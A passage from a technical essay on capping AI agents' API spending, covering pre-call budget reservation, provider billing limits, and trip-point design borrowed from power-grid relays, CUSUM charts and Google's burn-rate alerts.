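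A provider can also change what a setting does. When OpenAI introduced project budgets in May 2024, it told users on screen that "subsequent API requests will be rejected" after a project exceeded its budget (Willison, 2024). A customer later wrote in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that support staff had confirmed the limits now only triggered notifications. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI's statement from that period that requests "will continue to be processed without interruption". OpenAI now offers hard limits again. Operators can check whether a limit blocks requests by setting a very low one on a test project and trying to exceed it.

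### Reserving the worst case

None of the monthly caps accounts for the cost of the next call before allowing it. A run budget can, if the program sets aside enough money for the worst case and corrects the figure afterwards. With input at $3 per million tokens, output at $15 and $1.00 left in the budget, it works like this:

1. The program estimates the most that the next call could cost. The prompt has at most 20,000 tokens (6 cents) and the output cap is 4,000 (another 6 cents), so the worst case is 12 cents.
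2. It checks that 12 cents is available and subtracts it immediately, which leaves 88 cents.
3. It sends the call.
4. The provider reports 18,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which cost 6.9 cents. The program returns the unused 5.1 cents, and the budget stands at 93.1 cents.

If only 10 cents had been left at the second step, the program would have refused the call. TokenOps can also shrink the call to fit. The prompt needs 6 cents, which leaves 4 cents for output, enough for 2,666 tokens.

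The rule for admitting a call is

```
settled spending + outstanding reservations + new reservation <= budget
```

If no call costs more than its reservation, total spending can't exceed the budget, even with many calls in progress. Khan proves this for an abstract model of the bookkeeping and lists what has to be true for it to hold in practice.

The input estimate must never be too low. Khan's software uses the request's length in bytes, with extra allowance for Anthropic's models because tool descriptions can add tokens that a simple count misses. In the worst case Khan observed, the true count was 1.88 times the unadjusted estimate. The software doubles the estimate, which narrowly covers that case.

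The provider must also respect the output cap and keep its prices fixed during the run. Khan warns that hidden reasoning tokens can take some models over the cap, although according to OpenAI's current documentation, the cap includes these tokens.

Reservations depend on honest reporting only because of the refund. If the provider under-reports usage, the program returns too much money to the budget. Khan simulated this with a two-cent budget and 1,000 sessions for each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions overspent. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 overspent, by an average of 138 percent. Checking the true bill after every three calls cut that average to 23 percent. An operator could also remove the problem by giving no refunds, but that wastes a lot of the budget.

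Finally, every call has to go through the same count, and checking that count and subtracting from it have to happen as one step. Khan tested this with three agents sharing a budget of $0.00060, where each call cost $0.00023. When all three checked the budget before any recorded its spending, as in the catalogue's delegation cases, they spent $0.00069 and went over in all 30 trials. When Khan added a lock so that only one agent at a time could check and reserve, they never went over in 30 trials. But only one agent could make its call, because each had to reserve $0.00031 and two reservations would have exceeded the budget.

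If a program crashes after sending a call but before settling it, its records don't show whether the money was spent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for running agents that records such a call as "unknown" and does not automatically resend it. The cautious choice for a budget is to keep the reservation until the provider's records show whether the call was charged. Khan's software likewise gives no refund for a failed call.

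### Khan's comparison of five runtimes

Khan tested reservation against five existing ways to limit an agent. The task reproduced a reported bug in which an agent built with the LangGraph framework kept retrying after an error. Each system ran the task 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and a budget of two cents.

| System | What it limits | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 20 steps | 30 of 30 |
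| CrewAI | 5 iterations | 30 of 30 |
| AutoGen | 4 turns | 30 of 30 |
| LangGraph with a cost monitor | Dollars, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM gateway | Dollars, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's library | Dollars, reserved before each call | 0 of 30 |

Khan then repeated the comparison with three other models and a budget of $0.0054. The step and turn caps did worst on the Anthropic model, where spending reached 1,395 percent of the budget, or about 7.5 cents. The two systems that checked dollars after each call allowed one call too many and then stopped, while Khan's library never exceeded the budget.

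Step caps and checks after each call therefore differ greatly despite their identical scores in the table. A step cap has no connection to the dollar budget, so its overshoot can be almost any size. (Khan included step caps because developers use them to control costs.) A check after each call overshoots by less than the cost of one call when the agent makes its calls in sequence. That same call would use a large share of a half-cent budget but very little of a $50 budget.

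Khan acknowledges that each set of 30 runs is closer to a single observation, because the setting used makes a model's answers nearly identical each time. A separate test of Khan's library, with 160 runs on two models across four randomness settings, found no overspending and no wrongly refused calls. All the tasks were retry loops, so the tests don't cover other kinds of work, such as an agent working through long documents.

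The method of reserving budget matters more than the library that implements it. Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. A Python version with a cruder estimate overspent because it reserved too little.

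### What reservation costs

An estimate that is never too low is usually much too high. Over 5,190 calls, Khan's standard estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average. A version that adjusted its estimates based on past calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly lowered it to nearly 1, but added an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

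The program returns the surplus when the call settles, so over-reserving affects an agent working alone mostly near the end of its budget. It affects parallel agents sooner. If calls cost 10 cents but reserve 50, a $10 budget admits only 20 of them at once, although it could pay for 100. Once less than 50 cents is left, the program refuses every call, even if the remaining money would cover four.

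Khan saw this happen in a trial with Rig, another framework for building agents. With a five-cent budget, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused.

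## How long each kind of limit takes to act

A $50 budget takes five minutes to stop an agent that spends $600 an hour, and three and a half days to stop one that spends 60 cents an hour. Power engineers have a standard way to graph this relationship between how fast a problem grows and how soon protection acts.

### Time-current curves

A time-current curve shows how long a protective device takes to operate at each level of current, with current on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical. In an example from PAC Basics' *2 Key Metrics in Overcurrent Protection*, a relay takes 5.73 seconds to operate at 2,000 amperes. Both axes are logarithmic so that a wide range of values fits on one sheet. Durand (2015) points out in *Overcurrent Protection & Coordination for Industrial Applications* that logarithmic axes also turn the curves for heat damage into straight lines.

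Engineers want to interrupt larger currents sooner mainly because of heat. A conductor heats at a rate proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the current cuts the safe time to a quarter. Durand gives a transformer's thermal limit as 25 times its full-load current for two seconds. Since 25² × 2 = 1,250, the same transformer could carry 10 times its full-load current for 12.5 seconds, or 5 times for 50 seconds.

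A definite-time relay waits equally long for any current above its pickup setting. If engineers install several in series and give each a longer delay than the next one downstream, the relay nearest the power source waits longest, even though faults there draw the most current. Engineers developed inverse-time relays, which act faster on larger currents, partly to solve this problem, according to Electrical Engineering Portal's *The fundamentals of protection relay co-ordination and time/current grading principles*.

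The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the standard formula in IEC's *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2009):

```
t(G) = TMS × [ k / ((G/Gs)^α − 1) + c ]
```

- *t(G)* is the time in seconds that the relay takes to operate if the current stays at *G*.
- *G* is the measured current.
- *Gs* is the pickup setting.
- *TMS*, the time multiplier setting, stretches or shrinks the whole curve.
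- *k* and *c*, in seconds, and *α*, which has no unit, are constants that determine the curve's shape.

*Three-phase time overcurrent protection function* (Póka, 2016) lists the constants for the "very inverse" curve as *k* = 13.5, *c* = 0 and *α* = 1. Suppose the pickup is 400 amperes, the time multiplier is 1, and a fault draws 2,000 amperes. The current is five times the pickup, so the relay takes 13.5 / (5 − 1) = 3.375 seconds to act. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables* gives the same figure, rounded to 3.38. At twice the pickup the relay takes 13.5 seconds, and at ten times the pickup it takes 1.5 seconds.

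Real relays depart from the formula both just above the pickup and at high multiples of it. The calculated time approaches infinity near the pickup, and IEC lets the manufacturer guarantee operation only above a chosen threshold, which can be at most 1.3 times the pickup. Every inverse-time relay must also have a minimum operating time. The one Póka describes takes 0.71 seconds at 20 times the pickup and gets no faster above that.

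### The same curve for spending

The equivalent for an agent is a time-to-trip curve, with the spending rate on the horizontal axis. Suppose the agent spends a constant *x* dollars an hour.

A total cap of *B* dollars acts after *B/x* hours. Every point on its curve represents the same loss, just as every point on the transformer's damage line represents the same heating. Doubling the spending rate halves the time until the cap acts, whereas doubling the current quarters the time until the transformer is damaged.

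A token bucket holds up to *b* dollars and refills at *r* dollars an hour. An agent that spends *x* dollars an hour empties a full bucket in *b*/(*x* − *r*) hours. If *x* is no greater than *r*, the bucket never empties.

A step cap acts after a fixed number of turns, whatever they cost. If an agent takes one turn a minute, a cap of 100 turns stops it after 100 minutes. By then it has spent $5 if each turn costs five cents, or $100 if each costs a dollar. At a steady pace, the step cap therefore behaves like a definite-time relay and allows the largest losses when turns cost the most. It acts sooner only if the agent takes its turns faster.

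The time for a daily cap depends on the hour and on what other agents have spent. Take a $100 cap that resets at midnight and a runaway that spends $10 an hour:

- If it starts at 9 a.m. and nobody has spent anything, the cap acts at 7 p.m.
- If other agents have already spent $70 and then stop, the cap acts after three hours.
- If it starts at 8 p.m. with the budget untouched, it spends $40 by midnight, when the count returns to zero. The cap acts at 10 the next morning, after 14 hours and $140.

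The same daily cap never stops a lone agent that spends less than $4.17 an hour, because the cap resets before the agent reaches it. The Claude Code loop that cost $235 in four days would have stayed below the cap indefinitely.

### A token bucket is a very inverse relay

Dividing the top and bottom of the bucket's formula by *r* gives it the same form as the relay's:

```
bucket:  t = (b/r) / (x/r − 1)
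relay:   t = (TMS × 13.5) / (G/Gs − 1)
```

The ratio *x/r* is the spending rate as a multiple of the trip point, like the relay's *G/Gs*. The time an empty bucket takes to refill, *b/r*, replaces the relay's 13.5 seconds and its multiplier.

If the bucket holds $10 and refills at $2 an hour, *b/r* is five hours. An agent that spends $10 an hour, five times the trip point, empties it in 5 / (5 − 1) = 1.25 hours. The relay above took 3.375 seconds at five times its pickup, so the bucket follows the same curve 1,333 times more slowly. That is beyond the range of Póka's relay, whose multiplier goes up to 999.

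Only the IEC version of the curve matches. The American standard also has a curve called "very inverse", but it squares the multiple of the pickup. With the constants in *Adaptive Inverse-Time Elements Take Microprocessor-Based Technology Beyond Emulating Electromechanical Relays* (Guzmán, Anderson and Labuschagne, 2013), a relay on that curve takes about 1.31 seconds to trip at five times the pickup.

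The match also holds when the rate changes, provided it stays above the trip point. For a varying current, IEC requires a relay to operate at the time *T* when

```
∫ dt / t(G) = 1      (from 0 to T)
```

The relay adds up fractions of its operating time. If it needs ten seconds to trip at one current and two seconds at another, five seconds at the first current use up half the allowance, and one second at the second uses up the rest. Guzmán and colleagues explain the sum as the movement of the metal disc in an old relay, which trips the breaker when it has travelled a set distance. The empty fraction of the bucket corresponds to the distance the disc has travelled.

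Suppose an agent starts out spending $1 an hour, and its growing history raises that rate by $1 an hour every hour. The bucket stays full for the first hour. After that the agent spends faster than the bucket refills, and the bucket is empty about five and a half hours into the run.

Below the trip point, a token bucket and a relay can reset differently. The bucket refills gradually, much as the disc in an old electromechanical relay turned back. The IEC standard also allows a relay to reset immediately or after a fixed delay, and Póka's relay uses a fixed delay for the IEC curves.

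An inverse curve also lets short surges through. A transformer briefly draws a large current when it is switched on, and Durand cites a rule of thumb of 8 to 12 times full load for a tenth of a second. A very inverse relay with a multiplier of 1 takes 1.5 seconds to trip at ten times its pickup, so the surge ends before it trips. Similarly, an agent might spend $6 in its first ten minutes reading a large codebase, then $1 an hour after that. It would at first spend at 18 times the bucket's refill rate, but about $4.33 would remain in the bucket after ten minutes, and the balance would then start to rise.

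### A bucket and a cap together

The bucket and the total cap have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to give a run both. This table compares the same bucket ($2 refill, $10 size) with a $15 cap on the run, assuming that an empty bucket stops the agent.

| Spending rate | Bucket empties after | Cap acts after | Acts first | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 an hour | Never | 15 hours | Cap | $15.00 |
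| $4 an hour | 5 hours | 3.75 hours | Cap | $15.00 |
| $6 an hour | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours | Both | $15.00 |
| $20 an hour | 33 minutes | 45 minutes | Bucket | $11.11 |
| $100 an hour | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | Bucket | $10.20 |

The curves cross where *B/x* equals *b*/(*x* − *r*), which gives

```
x = B·r / (B − b) = 15 × 2 / (15 − 10) = $6 an hour
```

The cap acts first when spending is below $6 an hour, and the bucket acts first above that rate. If the cap were no larger than the bucket, the cap would act first at every spending rate.

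In this example the bucket saves little. Even at $100 an hour it cuts the loss only from $15 to $10.20, because the bucket is two thirds the size of the cap. With a cap of $200, the curves cross at about $2.11 an hour. At $100 an hour the bucket still stops the agent after six minutes and $10.20, while the cap alone would take two hours and allow the full $200. The bucket's main benefit is that it lets an operator raise the cap enough for long, healthy jobs without letting a fast runaway spend more.

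These times assume the meter is up to date. Any meter delay adds the same amount to every time on the curve, much as a relay's minimum operating time does. With a ten-minute delay, the bucket would stop the $100-an-hour agent after 16 minutes instead of six, after it had spent about $27. For the $50,000 accounting agent, which would empty the bucket in less than a second, the delay matters far more than the choice between a bucket and a cap.

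### Slowing and stopping

Many token buckets, including most providers' rate limits, slow an agent down without stopping it.

A runaway agent behind such a bucket spends the initial $10 and then continues at the refill rate of $2 an hour until someone stops it. That rate comes to $48 a day, or $1,440 over 30 days. In relay terms, the limit has picked up but never tripped, since a tripped breaker would cut the current to zero.

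The operator can solve this by adding a total cap of $15. After *t* hours, an agent that has emptied the bucket has spent *b* + *rt* dollars, so the cap acts after (15 − 10) / 2 = 2.5 hours for every agent that tries to spend more than $6 an hour. Without the bucket, the cap would have stopped the $100-an-hour agent after nine minutes. Slowing the agent therefore delays the trip without reducing the final loss, but it gives somebody over two hours to notice.

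By slowing the agent, the bucket also reduces overspending when the meter is late. If the cap relies on data that is ten minutes old, an agent spending $100 an hour goes $16.67 over the cap, while one that the bucket has slowed to $2 an hour goes over by 33 cents.

The other solution is to end or pause the run when the bucket is empty. This stops fast runaways within minutes, but it also stops a healthy run that has one unusually busy hour. A bucket that only slows the agent would have let that run finish late. A compromise is to slow the agent first and stop it only if the bucket stays nearly empty for, say, an hour. Even the strict rule also needs a total cap, because an agent that spends $1.90 an hour will never empty the bucket.

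### The bucket as a quality-control chart

A factory that fills bottles wants to know when a machine starts to overfill them. Single bottles vary too much to show a small change, so inspectors add up the excess over many bottles. In 1954 the statistician Ewan Page introduced a method for this called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, writes it as

```
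C_n = max(0, C_(n−1) + X_n − μ − k)
```

Here *X_n* is the latest measurement, *μ* is the normal average, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum *C* starts at zero and can't fall below it. When *C* exceeds a threshold *h*, the chart raises an alarm.

If *X_n* is an agent's spending in one hour and *μ* + *k* is the hourly refill, then *C* is the amount missing from the bucket. It is zero when the bucket is full and reaches the threshold *h* when the bucket is empty, so *h* is the bucket's size. Baron and Malov (2025) explain in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* that the same recursion describes queues and stored goods. For example, a warehouse's stock rises with deliveries and falls with demand, but can't go below zero.

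A token bucket used as a tripwire is therefore also a statistical test, CUSUM. Statisticians have proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms, according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021). The proof assumes independent measurements and known patterns of variation before and after the change. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the best reference value, *μ* + *k*, is halfway between the normal average and the average to be detected. A refill of $2 an hour would then suit an agent that normally spends $1.50 an hour and spends $2.50 when something is wrong.

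A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a change at measurement 500 that is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 measurements later. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at measurement 112.

Larger buckets make false alarms much rarer, because the time between them grows roughly exponentially with the threshold. Suppose healthy spending averages $1.50 an hour with a standard deviation of $1, and the refill is $2. Bourazas's table then gives these sizes:

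| Bucket size | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|
| $3.50 | 200 hours |
| $4.39 | 500 hours |
| $5.07 | 1,000 hours |

The largest bucket trips falsely about one-fifth as often as the smallest, and a fast runaway costs only about $1.57 more. A $10 bucket would take about 141,000 hours, or 16 years, to trip falsely, according to a standard approximation that Bourazas also gives.

The 16-year figure is unreliable because the calculation assumes that each hour's spending is independent of the last, but an agent in the middle of an expensive task will probably have another expensive hour. In Bourazas's example, a moderate correlation between successive measurements cuts the time between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38. Agent spending is also unlikely to follow a bell curve, since most runs are cheap and a few are very expensive. The exponential relationship still makes a slightly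 larger bucket worth trying when false trips are common, but the operator has to get the actual rate from records of healthy runs.

After a trip, CUSUM theory also helps an investigator decide where to start reading the agent's log. Bourazas estimates that a change began just after the sum was last at zero, which corresponds to the last moment the bucket was full.

Quality-control engineers often pair CUSUM with a Shewhart chart, which judges each measurement on its own. CUSUM is better at finding small, persistent changes, while the Shewhart chart catches large ones immediately. For an agent, a limit on the cost of a single call works like the Shewhart chart. The 2-million-token call in Khan's catalogue would cost $6 at $3 per million tokens. A full $10 bucket would allow that call, but a $1 limit per call would block it.

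### Google's burn-rate alerts

Engineers who keep websites running have arrived at a similar curve for errors, described in Google's *Alerting on SLOs*. A service that promises to answer 99.9 percent of requests correctly over 30 days has an error budget of 0.1 percent. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up that budget, as a multiple of the sustainable rate, like *x/r* for a bucket. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, at 10 it lasts three days, and at 1,000 it lasts 43 minutes.

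Google advises against alerts that wait for a problem to last a fixed time. If an alert waits an hour, a total outage uses 140 percent of the month's budget before the alert fires. The timer also restarts whenever the service briefly recovers, so an outage of five minutes in every ten would never trigger an alert with a ten-minute timer. An agent that works in bursts could escape a spending limit that uses such a timer. If it repeatedly spends a dollar a minute for five minutes and then pauses for five, it averages $30 an hour but never stays above $2 an hour for ten minutes straight. The $10 bucket runs out during the third burst, after about 21 minutes.

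A single burn-rate threshold leaves a different gap. If an alert fires only when the burn rate over the past hour exceeds 36, a service burning at 35 never triggers it and uses up the month's budget in under 21 hours. Google therefore recommends several thresholds over different periods. They translate easily into money. For a budget of $720 over 30 days, or $1 an hour, the alerts would fire when spending exceeded

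- $14.40 in one hour (a burn rate of 14.4),
- $36 in six hours (a burn rate of 6), or
- $72 in three days (a burn rate of 1).

Google also lists a one-day threshold, but it comes to $72 as well, so it makes no difference when spending is steady. Each alert has a second, shorter window, one twelfth as long in the two fastest alerts. The one-hour alert also requires a high rate over the past five minutes, so it stops soon after the rate falls. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes the same scheme in a commercial monitoring product.

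Together these thresholds approximate an inverse-time curve in steps. The table compares them with a bucket that refills at $1 an hour and holds $14.40, assuming no earlier spending.

| Spending rate | First alert | Spent by then | Bucket empties | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | 36 hours | $72.00 | 14.4 hours | $28.80 |
| $5 an hour | 14.4 hours | $72.00 | 3.6 hours | $18.00 |
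| $10 an hour | 3.6 hours | $36.00 | 1.6 hours | $16.00 |
| $20 an hour | 43 minutes | $14.40 | 45 minutes | $15.16 |
| $100 an hour | 8.6 minutes | $14.40 | 8.7 minutes | $14.55 |

At high rates the two are nearly identical. At lower rates the alerts take longer to trigger, and the delay jumps at each threshold. An agent that spends $15 an hour triggers an alert after 58 minutes, but one that spends $14 an hour doesn't trigger one for more than two and a half hours.

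The delay is partly deliberate, because a slow problem leaves more time to respond. Google sends the two faster alerts to an engineer immediately and turns the slower ones into tickets for the next working day. A bucket has only one response unless the operator adds others. Windows are also easier to set up from existing hourly spending reports, whereas a bucket needs its own running count.

Short windows exaggerate isolated events when there is little activity. If a service receives ten requests an hour and one fails, the burn rate for that hour is 100, and by Google's calculation that one failure uses 13.9 percent of the month's error budget. Likewise, a single $3 call registers as $180 an hour in a one-minute window, even if the agent does nothing for the rest of the day, while a bucket counts it as $3.

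Alerts of this kind also depend on somebody responding in time. A service with a 99.999 percent success target uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds during a total outage, and many monitoring systems take measurements less often than that. Google concludes that no alert can protect such a budget and that engineers must instead make a total outage very unlikely. The accounting agent would have spent the $720 in 52 seconds. To protect a budget from an agent that fast, a limit has to block its calls automatically.

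## Where to set the trip point

A limit that automatically blocks an agent's calls can stop good work as easily as a runaway agent. How often it stops good work depends mainly on the trip point. Power engineers' rule is to set the trip point above the greatest normal load and below the smallest fault.

### Above the load and below the fault

Suppose a line carries at most 1,000 amperes in normal use, and the weakest short circuit on it draws 2,400. A relay set to trip at 1,700 amperes will detect every fault and never trip under normal load. But the wire limits the current that reaches a distant fault. If the weakest fault on a long line draws only 900 amperes, no trip point can catch every fault without also tripping under some normal loads.

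In North America, engineers can't simply lower the pickup until it catches the weak fault. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the high-voltage grid, has a standard on loadability, meaning how much a line can carry before its relays trip. The standard, *PRC-023-6*, lists 13 criteria, and the owner must meet one of them at each end of a line. Under the first, the relays must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating for a load that lasts about four hours. If that rating is 1,000 amperes, the relays must not trip at 1,500 or less. Under the same requirement, they must still protect against all faults.

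When load and fault currents overlap, engineers also measure voltage. A short circuit pulls the voltage down sharply while a heavy load lowers it only a little, so a relay that divides voltage by current can often distinguish them even when the current is the same. The standard requires owners to check their settings at 85 percent of normal voltage. At that voltage and 150 percent of the rated current, the ratio of voltage to current is 0.85/1.5, or 57 percent of its usual full-load value, and the relay must still treat this as load.

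Engineers find the settings hard to get right even with a written rule. NERC's protection working group posted example calculations in March 2025. It then wrote separate guidance on how to apply the criteria, and that guidance was still waiting for approval in July 2026 (Ndusorouwa, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*).

The rule works differently for an agent's spending rate than for its total spending. No limit on the rate separates a slow runaway, such as the Claude Code loop that cost $2.45 an hour, from a healthy agent reading a large codebase.

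A cap on a run's total cost doesn't have this problem, because every runaway eventually reaches it. The upper boundary is then the amount the operator is willing to lose per runaway, and the lower boundary is still the cost of the most expensive healthy run. AWS similarly refuses to set a project's spend limit below a cautious estimate of what the project will probably spend.

### Counting the false trips

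Grid regulators also check how the settings perform by dividing the number of misoperations by the total number of protection system operations, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations out of 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. The working group chose the two most common causes of misoperations, incorrect settings and relay failures, for its first annual analysis, which it planned to publish by the end of 2026.

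Newer regional figures are similar. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports a misoperation rate of 6.0 percent for 2025, up from 4.6 percent in 2024. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, reported 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. All these counts include relays that tripped late or not at all, so the share of false trips is somewhat lower.

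Regulators take a rate of one in eighteen seriously because relay errors often accompany larger problems. Of 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024, 34 involved a misoperation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy, quotes an assessment that misoperations have made most cascading blackouts worse. When a relay trips a healthy line, its current moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

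A false trip usually just stops an agent's spending, so it is less dangerous than a false trip on the grid. An operator can still copy the regulators' method by having someone label each trip as a runaway or a healthy run. The share of trips that stopped healthy runs shows whether the trip point is too low.

### How much healthy runs vary

The cost of a healthy run is harder to determine than the rating of a power line. Bai, Huang and colleagues (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026) ran eight models on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each model tried each task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Runs on the same task differed by up to 30-fold in tokens.

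Token use varied even more between tasks than between runs of the same task. The task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, and the tasks with high token use also varied most from run to run.

Experts' judgements of how long a task would take were a poor guide to its token use. Of the tasks they expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task they rated at over an hour. The agents did little better when Bai and colleagues asked them to estimate their own token use in advance. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. A cap based on the agent's own estimate would therefore stop a lot of legitimate work. Estimating also costs money, from under 6 percent of the task's price with GPT-5.2 to more than double its price with two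 older Claude models.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) studied fewer tasks but repeated each one more often. It ran one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks from the same benchmark. Smékal wrote each task in twelve ways, from a full specification to a raw error log, and ran every version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

The costs of runs with identical settings typically had a spread factor (geometric standard deviation) of 1.34. If the median run costs $1, about two thirds of runs cost between 75 cents and $1.34. None of the ways of writing the task noticeably changed the spread. In dollars, the spread grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so it makes sense to set a cap as a multiple of the normal cost rather than a fixed amount above it.

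Changing the settings changed the cost much more. Replacing the full specification with a short description of the problem raised the cost by 13 percent on one task and 115 percent on another. Raising the thinking effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the task.

Smékal's experiment also produced nuisance trips by accident. The runs originally had a limit of 60 turns, well above the median of 38 for the longest of the five tasks, but the limit still stopped 112 runs. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished successfully. The original limit affected runs with short task descriptions most, because agents needed more turns when they had less information.

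### Calculating a cap

The spread factor gives a rough cap if costs follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, one value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the middle. The cap that stops one healthy run in 1,000 is therefore

```
cap = median × 1.34^3.09 = median × 2.5
```

If the median run costs $2, the cap is about $5.

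This works for a task that the operator has run many times with the same settings. For a new task, the operator has to predict the median first, and the prediction may be wrong. Smékal tested a method that learns from four tasks which settings are relatively expensive, then makes one test run of a fifth task, costing 11 cents on average, to find its general price level. The predictions were typically 36 percent off, compared with 161 percent without the test run. The true cost was less than 1.9 times the prediction in 90 percent of settings.

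The factor of 1.9 covers only the typical cost of a setting. To cover single runs, the operator has to combine the prediction error with the ordinary variation between runs. If both are lognormal, the 1.9 implies a standard deviation of ln(1.9)/1.28 = 0.50 in the logarithm of the prediction, and the variation between runs has a log standard deviation of ln(1.34) = 0.29. If the two are independent, they combine to √(0.50² + 0.29²) = 0.58, which is a spread factor of about 1.79.

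| Healthy runs that the cap stops | Familiar task | New task, after one test run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5 × median | 2.1 × prediction |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 × | 3.9 × |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 × | 6.0 × |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 × | 8.7 × |

For the same rate of nuisance trips, a familiar $2 task needs a $5 cap, while a new task predicted to cost $2 needs a $12 cap.

The results of Bai and colleagues offer a partial check. With a spread factor of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.9 times as much as the cheapest on average, and they found a ratio of about 2 with different models. But this distribution would almost never produce a 30-fold difference, even in 16,000 runs. Smékal takes the 30-fold figure to describe repeats with the same model. If that is right, some tasks have a much longer tail of expensive runs than the calculation allows for, and the multiples in the table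 are minimum values.

An operator with enough records can set the cap directly from past runs, without the assumption. But if one run in 1,000 should exceed the cap, 200 past runs have only an 18 percent chance of including one that does. Records collected under an older cap contain no runs above it, so a new cap based on them would come out too low. Smékal avoided this by repeating all the stopped runs under a higher limit.

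One cap for every kind of task works badly. The median cost of a run ranged from 11 cents to $1.16 across Smékal's five tasks. A cap of 2.5 times the highest median would be $2.91, which would let a runaway agent on the cheapest task spend 26 times that task's median. A cap also doesn't carry over from one setting to another. One calculated at low thinking effort would stop about nine in ten runs at maximum effort, even on the task that the change affected least.

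One nuisance trip in 1,000 runs is also an arbitrary target. The operator can instead add up both kinds of loss and look for the cheapest cap. Suppose that the median run costs $2, one run in 1,000 is a runaway, and each false trip costs $50 in lost work and staff time. For every 1,000 runs, the losses are:

| Cap | Spent by the runaway | False trips | Cost of false trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
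| $4 | $4 | 8.9 | $447 | $451 |
| $5 | $5 | 0.9 | $44 | $49 |
| $7 | $7 | 0.01 | $0.47 | $7.47 |
| $20 | $20 | 0 | $0 | $20 |

The best cap is about $7, or 3.5 times the median. Setting it too low is much more expensive than setting it too high. A long tail of expensive runs would raise the best cap further. Cheaper false trips lower the best cap, to about $5.30 if someone can resume a stopped run with one click at a cost of $1.

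### When most trips are false

A nuisance rate of 1 percent sounds low. But if one run in 1,000 is a runaway, the other 999 produce about ten false trips for each real one. Ten out of eleven trips are then false. In general, if a share *p* of runs are runaways, all of them trip, and a share *q* of healthy runs trip too, the share of trips that are real is

```
p / (p + (1 − p) × q)
```

A slightly higher cap prevents most false trips. On a familiar task, a cap of 2.0 times the median stops 1 percent of healthy runs, so only about one trip in eleven catches a real runaway. At 2.5 times the median, half of the trips do, and at 3.0 times, ten out of eleven do. However, each runaway costs 50 percent more at 3.0 than at 2.0.

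On a new task, the same improvement requires raising the trip point from 3.9 to 8.7 times the predicted cost. If a typical run costs $200, the operator may not be willing to pay 8.7 times that for every runaway. Some healthy runs then cost more than the highest acceptable loss, so load and fault overlap, and the operator needs something besides cost to tell them apart.

### Telling a stuck agent from a busy one

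If expensive runs usually failed, stopping them would sacrifice little useful work. Comparisons between tasks offer some evidence that they do. Bai and colleagues found lower success rates on more expensive tasks, and models generally used more tokens on the tasks that none of them could solve. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on those than on the tasks that every model solved, perhaps because it had no reliable way to detect that it couldn't solve a task and stop.

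High cost is a weaker sign of failure when comparing runs of the same task. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. An operator who stopped all the most expensive runs would lose many correct answers.

Repetition is a more direct sign. In the same experiment, the more expensive runs repeated views and edits of the same files much more often. But a simple limit on repeated file actions would cause many false trips, because an agent often has a good reason to reread a file it has edited. On 230 tasks that every model solved, about half of the more expensive models' file actions were repeats.

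A stricter test looks for identical actions with identical results. After each tool call, the program records the tool's name, arguments and output. If the same combination appears, say, five times in the last ten calls, the program stops the agent. Rereading an edited file doesn't count, because the contents have changed. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 on one corrupted record averaged $3.33 a call, so if its failed calls were identical, this test would have stopped it after about $17.

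Some healthy agents repeat themselves exactly, such as one that checks every minute whether a long build has finished. The program can exempt the tools used for such checks or make the agent wait longer between them. It should also ignore timestamps and request numbers when comparing results, since otherwise no two would match.

The test misses a loop in which something changes each time, as when one agent writes, another criticises, and every draft is new. To catch such a loop, the program needs to track a measure of progress, such as the number of failing tests or unreconciled records, and stop the run if that number hasn't improved for a set number of turns.

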